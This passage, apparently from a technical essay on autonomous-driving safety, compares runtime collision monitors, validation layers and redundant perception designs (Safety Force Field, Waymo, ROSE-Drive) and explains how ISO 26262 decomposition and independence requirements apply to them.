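Some separate monitors still rely on learned perception. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) presents a monitor that uses a learned encoder to turn each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers. It measures how far this embedding is from a reference embedding, compares the distance with a threshold and applies a temporal rule to the results. The logic is exact, but its input is only as reliable as the encoder. If the driving network uses the same encoder, an encoder error can cause both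 the network and the monitor to fail.

### Monitors in practice

Nvidia's Safety Force Field is a collision monitor that calculates a "claimed set" for each road user (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, 2019). A claimed set is the space the road user would occupy over time while braking, from the gentlest braking the rule permits to the hardest physically possible. Before two claimed sets overlap, each road user must brake by at least the required amount or do something equally effective. Such braking never enlarges a claimed set, so road users cannot collide if they all follow the rule.

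The Safety Force Field deliberately leaves traffic lights, signs and right of way to a different layer. Nistér and colleagues want collision avoidance to work even if the car misreads a light. If the car misses a red light, the monitor would make it brake for any crossing vehicle it detects but would not otherwise stop it from entering the junction, so the red-light rule needs a separate check.

Nistér and colleagues treat two kinds of perception error differently. When a distance or speed is uncertain, the monitor uses the most dangerous value in the estimated range. When a perception system might miss an object, the monitor calculates limits separately for three perception systems and permits only actions that at least two of them allow. If each system wrongly permits a dangerous action 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority does so about 0.03% of the time. If all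 three make this error together 0.2% of the time, the majority's error rate is at least 0.2%.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a similar separation in the company's driverless cars. One large model combines camera, lidar and radar data and generates the car's trajectory. Its parts exchange learned embeddings, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a structured form. Waymo uses these structured outputs for safety checks while the car is driving, and a separate validation layer in the car verifies each trajectory.

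The structured outputs are symbols in the sense used here, and Waymo applies the checks outside the model that generates the trajectory. But that model also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the validation layer may not be fully independent of it. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. This is strong evidence for the safety of the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

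*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what outside checks add in simulation. The system leaves the driving model unchanged and adds handwritten driving skills and a filter that checks every command. Every quarter of a second, a small vision-language model looks for situations that need a skill, such as an obstacle to pass. A skill stays active until its task is complete, even if the vision-language model no longer requests it. This works like the "waiting" state, but is written in ordinary code. The driving model can keep steering while a skill controls the speed.

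They compared several versions on 62 routes with a driving model called AutoMoT.

| Version | Successful routes |
|---|---|
| AutoMoT alone | 39 |
| AutoMoT with perception and safety checks | 41 |
| Full system | 60 |
| Full system with a rule-based planner instead of AutoMoT | 27 |

The safety checks alone made little difference, because a filter can block a bad command but cannot plan a way around a parked lorry. Replacing the learned model with handwritten planning gave much worse results than keeping it. The comparison probably overstates the gain from the full system, since 18 of the routes were ones where AutoMoT did badly, and each version ran only once per route.

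Huang and colleagues also improved the outside code without retraining any network. They used coding agents to revise the skills in three stages, each with a different set of test routes. They tested each stage on Longest6, a set of routes not used in the revisions. AutoMoT's driving score rose from 25 on its own to 36, 44 and 52 after the three stages. The score for SimLingo, another driving model, rose from 22 to 36, 39 and 47.

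Their results also allow a rough comparison of shared and separate perception. With AutoMoT and TransFuser++, the outside code gets its scene description from network weights that the driving model already uses. SimLingo uses only cameras, and the outside code adds a separate network that uses both cameras and lidar. The table shows how many percentage points the full system added to the success rate on two versions of the Bench2Drive test.

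| Driving model | Perception for the outside code | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Separate | +21.8 | +17.3 |
| TransFuser++ | Shared | +22.7 | +16.4 |
| AutoMoT | Shared | +17.3 | +26.8 |

Separate perception brought no consistent advantage. But most of the gain came from better manoeuvres, so these totals are weak evidence of how often a shared perception error caused a safety check to fail. Measuring that would require a test that hides objects from the shared network.

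Redundancy can also go inside the network, as Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*. In their design, each type of sensor has its own encoder, and a transformer combines the encoders' outputs. If fog degrades the camera, the lidar encoder still supplies information. They compare this design to the independent subsystems that car safety standards call for.

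Kirchner and colleagues' planned implementation weakens the comparison. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills in the gaps and passes the combined data to a single vision transformer. An error in that transformer, or in the alignment of the two sensors, would affect both sources. They report no experiments and leave it to future work to determine whether the paths are independent.

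### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics and software, assigns safety requirements to four levels, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a component inherits the highest level of any requirement it has to meet. If a manufacturer assigns level D to "do not run a red light" and puts the rule into the weights of a perception model, the whole network has to meet level D unless the manufacturer can show that the learned layers cannot interfere with the rule. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a learned camera network meets level D.

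The standard lets a manufacturer lower the levels through decomposition, which divides a requirement between two components. Each component must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) adds that the edition then in force, which ISO revised in 2018, highly recommended independent parallel redundancy in software at level D and recommended it at level C.

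Compiled weights are a poor candidate for the independent component because they share a file, a chip and usually memory with the learned layers. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) describes how safety levels restrict which functions can run together and require memory isolation between them. A code module with its own protected memory could come closer to meeting these conditions, but it would then effectively be a separate monitor.

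A separate monitor that relies on the network's "red" output also cannot meet the requirement alone, because it fails whenever the network misses the light. Decomposition therefore requires a second source of the "red" symbol as well as a second copy of the rule.

A system can also miss a red light without any fault in the ISO 26262 sense, since every component can work as designed. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that such perception failures fall under a different standard, ISO 21448. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the rule runs correctly when hardware or software fails, and separately that perception is good enough when nothing has failed. An exact module helps only with the first task.

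Shutting down a faulty function does not always make a vehicle safe, though ISO 26262 largely assumes it does. A driverless car on a motorway has to keep steering. A monitor for such a car needs a fallback it can carry out itself, such as stopping on the hard shoulder, using sensors that still work after the main perception model has failed.
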